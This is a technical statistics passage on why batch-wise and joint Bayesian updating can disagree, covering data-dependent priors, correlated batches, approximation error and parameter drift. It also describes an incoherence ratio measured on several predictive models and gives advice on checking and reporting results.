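Suppose 100 machines each have four observations with variance 1, and each uses a prior worth one observation, centred on its own batch mean. Each posterior has precision 5, so multiplying all 100 gives a posterior with precision 500. One analysis of all 400 observations with the same kind of prior has precision 401. Both results are centred on the overall mean, but the multiplied posterior's intervals are about 10% too narrow.

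A fixed prior causes the same problem if every machine uses it in full. The usual remedy, as in *Asymptotically Exact, Embarrassingly Parallel MCMC* (2013), is to raise the prior to the power 1/M on each of M machines, so that the product of their posteriors contains the prior once. The machines can then work separately until their results are combined. *A Bayesian Bi-Directional Splitting Framework for Variable Selection in Large Datasets* (2026) uses the same method for regression.

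This remedy also works for the 100 data-centred priors. Raising each one to the power 1/100 multiplies its variance by 100, so each posterior has precision 4.01 and the product has precision 401. The product's centre is the average of the batch means, which equals the overall mean because the batches are the same size. With unequal batches, the small ones would have too much influence on the combined prior's centre. If a prior has collapsed to a point, raising it to a power doesn't change it.

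A more general solution is to divide each posterior by the prior that produced it. In the example, dividing N(batch mean, 1/5) by N(batch mean, 1) leaves a curve with precision 4 centred on the batch mean, which is the batch's likelihood. The product of the 100 likelihoods has precision 400, and the analyst can apply a single prior of her choice to it. She needs to know the prior each machine used, and each prior must be positive at every value that matters, because division can't recover the likelihood where the prior is zero.

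### Other faults that look the same

Batch-wise and joint answers can differ even when the prior is fixed, often because the analyst has treated correlated batches as independent. Du (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian inference with correlated heavy-ion datasets*, studied this with simulated data modelled on collisions between atomic nuclei. One dataset had three measurements of how many particles a collision produces, and the other had three measurements of how unevenly those particles flow outward. Both depended on the same four unknowns. Du varied the correlation between the errors in the two datasets and compared a joint analysis with batch-wise updating that ignored the correlation.

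The answer that ignored the correlation agreed with the joint answer when the datasets were uncorrelated, and the two moved further apart as the correlation grew. But because the first answer was still a product of two likelihoods, it was the same whichever dataset came first, so reversing the order can't detect the error. To detect it, the analyst has to compare her answer with a joint analysis that includes the correlation.

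Ignoring the correlation does not always make the results overconfident. The second dataset was more informative about two of the four unknowns once Du accounted for the correlation. Accounting for it requires the likelihood of the second dataset given the first. If the analyst doesn't know the correlation, Du suggests trying several plausible values to see how much the results change.

Batches can also be correlated because they share an unknown. In *ab posteriori ad priori*, Tom Loredo warns against averaging over such an unknown in each batch and then multiplying the results. Suppose two batches of four observations come from an instrument with an unknown calibration error of variance 1. With a flat prior on θ, each batch gives θ a posterior variance of 1.25, and multiplying the posteriors gives 0.625. The correct variance is 1.125, because taking more readings from the same instrument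 doesn't reduce its calibration error. The analyst should multiply the batch likelihoods first and then average over the calibration error.

A second cause of disagreement is approximation. *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025) analyses a common cycle in which the analyst updates on a batch, replaces the posterior with the closest member of a convenient family of distributions, and uses that as the next prior. Small errors can build up from batch to batch, as they did in the astronomers' program BEHR.

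*Information Geometry of Message Passing* (2026) gives a more severe example, with 400 data points arriving in batches of 40. It compares two approximate methods, PVMP and NGMP, for estimating 33 weights that describe how the noise varies. After all the batches, PVMP's variance for a typical weight was about a seventh of NGMP's. PVMP's estimates were already more certain after the first 40 points than NGMP's were after all 400, and later batches could not correct this. NGMP's final result was close to its result from fitting all 400 points at once. An analyst can check whether the prior is at fault by making the approximation more accurate, for example by using more simulation draws. If the prior is the cause, the gap between the batch-wise and joint results will remain.

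A third possibility is that θ changed between batches. With a fixed prior and a model that assumes a constant θ, batch-wise and joint updating still agree, but on an average of two different values of θ. The warning sign is that the batches give very different answers when analysed separately, as in the worked example, where the means are 1 and 3.

The analyst could instead let θ change between batches by a random amount with variance 1. With a flat prior on θ's first value, her estimate of the current value is 2.67 if B is the later batch and 1.33 if A is. The order should matter here because the later batch gives more information about the current value. Batch-wise and joint updating still agree as long as both use this model and keep the true order.

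| Fault | Do the two orders agree? | Does batch-wise match joint? | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior set from the first batch | Usually not | Usually not | Fix the prior and rerun |
| A separate full prior in every batch, posteriors multiplied | Yes | No | Divide out the priors |
| Correlated batches treated as independent | Yes | No | Use the likelihood of B given A |
| Posterior approximated between batches | Often not | Often not | Improve the approximation |
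| θ changed, but the model keeps it constant | Yes | Yes | Compare the batches, then model the change |

### Measuring incoherence in working models

Reason and colleagues developed a way to measure violations of the martingale condition in any model that makes predictions and updates them. To calculate their incoherence ratio, they draw a block of future data from the model's own forecast, update the model on it and record how a prediction changes. They repeat this many times, starting from the same fitted model. The ratio is

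Ψ = (size of the average change)² / (average squared distance of the changes from that average).

If the model is coherent, the changes average zero, so Ψ is zero. When Ψ is 1, the predictable drift is as large as the response to the simulated data. For the learner who squares every likelihood, the probability of the heads-prone coin moves from 0.75 to either 0.964 or 0.25, with an average change of −0.054. The variance of the changes is 0.120, so Ψ is 0.054²/0.120, or 0.024.

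When a prediction is a whole distribution, Reason and colleagues turn it into a list of numbers and measure changes in the list. The value of Ψ depends on how they do this and on the block size, so it can rank models on the same problem but has no universal scale.

The experiments used three regression and five classification datasets. The table gives the median Ψ over the regression datasets for some of the models tested.

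| Model | How it updates | Median Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process (a flexible model for curves), fixed hyperparameters | Exact conditioning | 0.000 |
| Gaussian process, refitted hyperparameters | Re-estimates the hyperparameters from all the data | 0.002 |
| TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to predict from tables | Adds the new data to its input | 0.10 or 0.12, depending on the version |
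| Nearest neighbours | Looks up similar cases again | 0.47 |
| BART, a Bayesian model built from decision trees | Reruns its sampler | 0.71 |
| CatBoost, a non-Bayesian model built from decision trees | Refits from scratch | 0.90 |

The second row is empirical Bayes with the prior recomputed at each update. It violates the martingale condition, but its ratio is hundreds of times smaller than BART's, even though BART's prior is fixed. Most of BART's incoherence was simulation error. Rerunning its sampler on the same data changed the predictions by about as much as updating on new data did.

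These datasets suited empirical Bayes because the models had between 154 and 1,000 training observations and only a few hyperparameters. The result is consistent with the formula for a normal mean, but it doesn't show that refitting is harmless with eight groups or a thousand candidate variables.

Reason and colleagues tested how incoherence affects the choice of which data to collect. In 1,000 simulated classification problems, eight approximate models each chose one of ten small batches. Two standard formulas for the value of new data always agree if the model is coherent, but for these models they led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions. The valuations tended to be more distorted for models with a higher Ψ.

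Ψ did not predict how much harm a disagreement did. Across the eight models, average harm had a rank correlation of 0.24 with Ψ and 0.90 with the size of the model's prediction errors. Two models had almost the same Ψ, about 0.010, but a disagreement did nearly nine times as much harm to one as to the other. Reason and colleagues conclude that predictive accuracy mainly determines the harm. The evidence for this is strongest in the averages, which cover only eight models. Across individual disagreements, the correlation between harm and prediction error was just 0.21.

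The disagreement can also matter when Ψ is small. In another experiment, a regression model used an approximation that ignored correlations between its parameters, and its Ψ was about 0.001 for an update on all the available data. Selecting data one point at a time with one of the two formulas taught the model less than selecting points at random. With the other formula, the model did almost as well as exact Bayesian updating. The inconsistency was small overall, but it varied enough between candidate points to change which one looked best.

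### Checking and reporting

An analyst whose data arrive in batches can check for these problems by rerunning the analysis with the batches in a different order, and then with all the data at once. She should compare any gap between the results with the posterior standard deviation, and consider whether it would change a decision that depends on the result. Repeating the check with the prior held fixed will show whether the prior's dependence on the data caused the gap.

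*Online Bayesian Inference for a Dirichlet Process Mixture of Binary Logit Models* (2026) is an example of good practice. It processes the data in several orders, compares the sequential posterior with one computed from all the data, and varies the accuracy of the approximation and the width of the prior. It notes that results partway through will differ between orders because each order has covered different observations.

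Someone who publishes a result for others to build on should report the likelihood, or enough to reconstruct it. For normal data with known variance, the number of observations and their mean are enough. In more complicated models, the raw data may be the only adequate summary. If later measurements could share errors with the published ones, readers also need the correlations between those errors.

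An analyst who publishes a posterior without the data should also state her prior and how she chose it. Suppose she centres her prior on the mean of four observations, which is 1, and reports the posterior N(1, 1/5). A reader who assumes she used the fixed prior N(0, 1) and divides it out will conclude that the four observations averaged 1.25.
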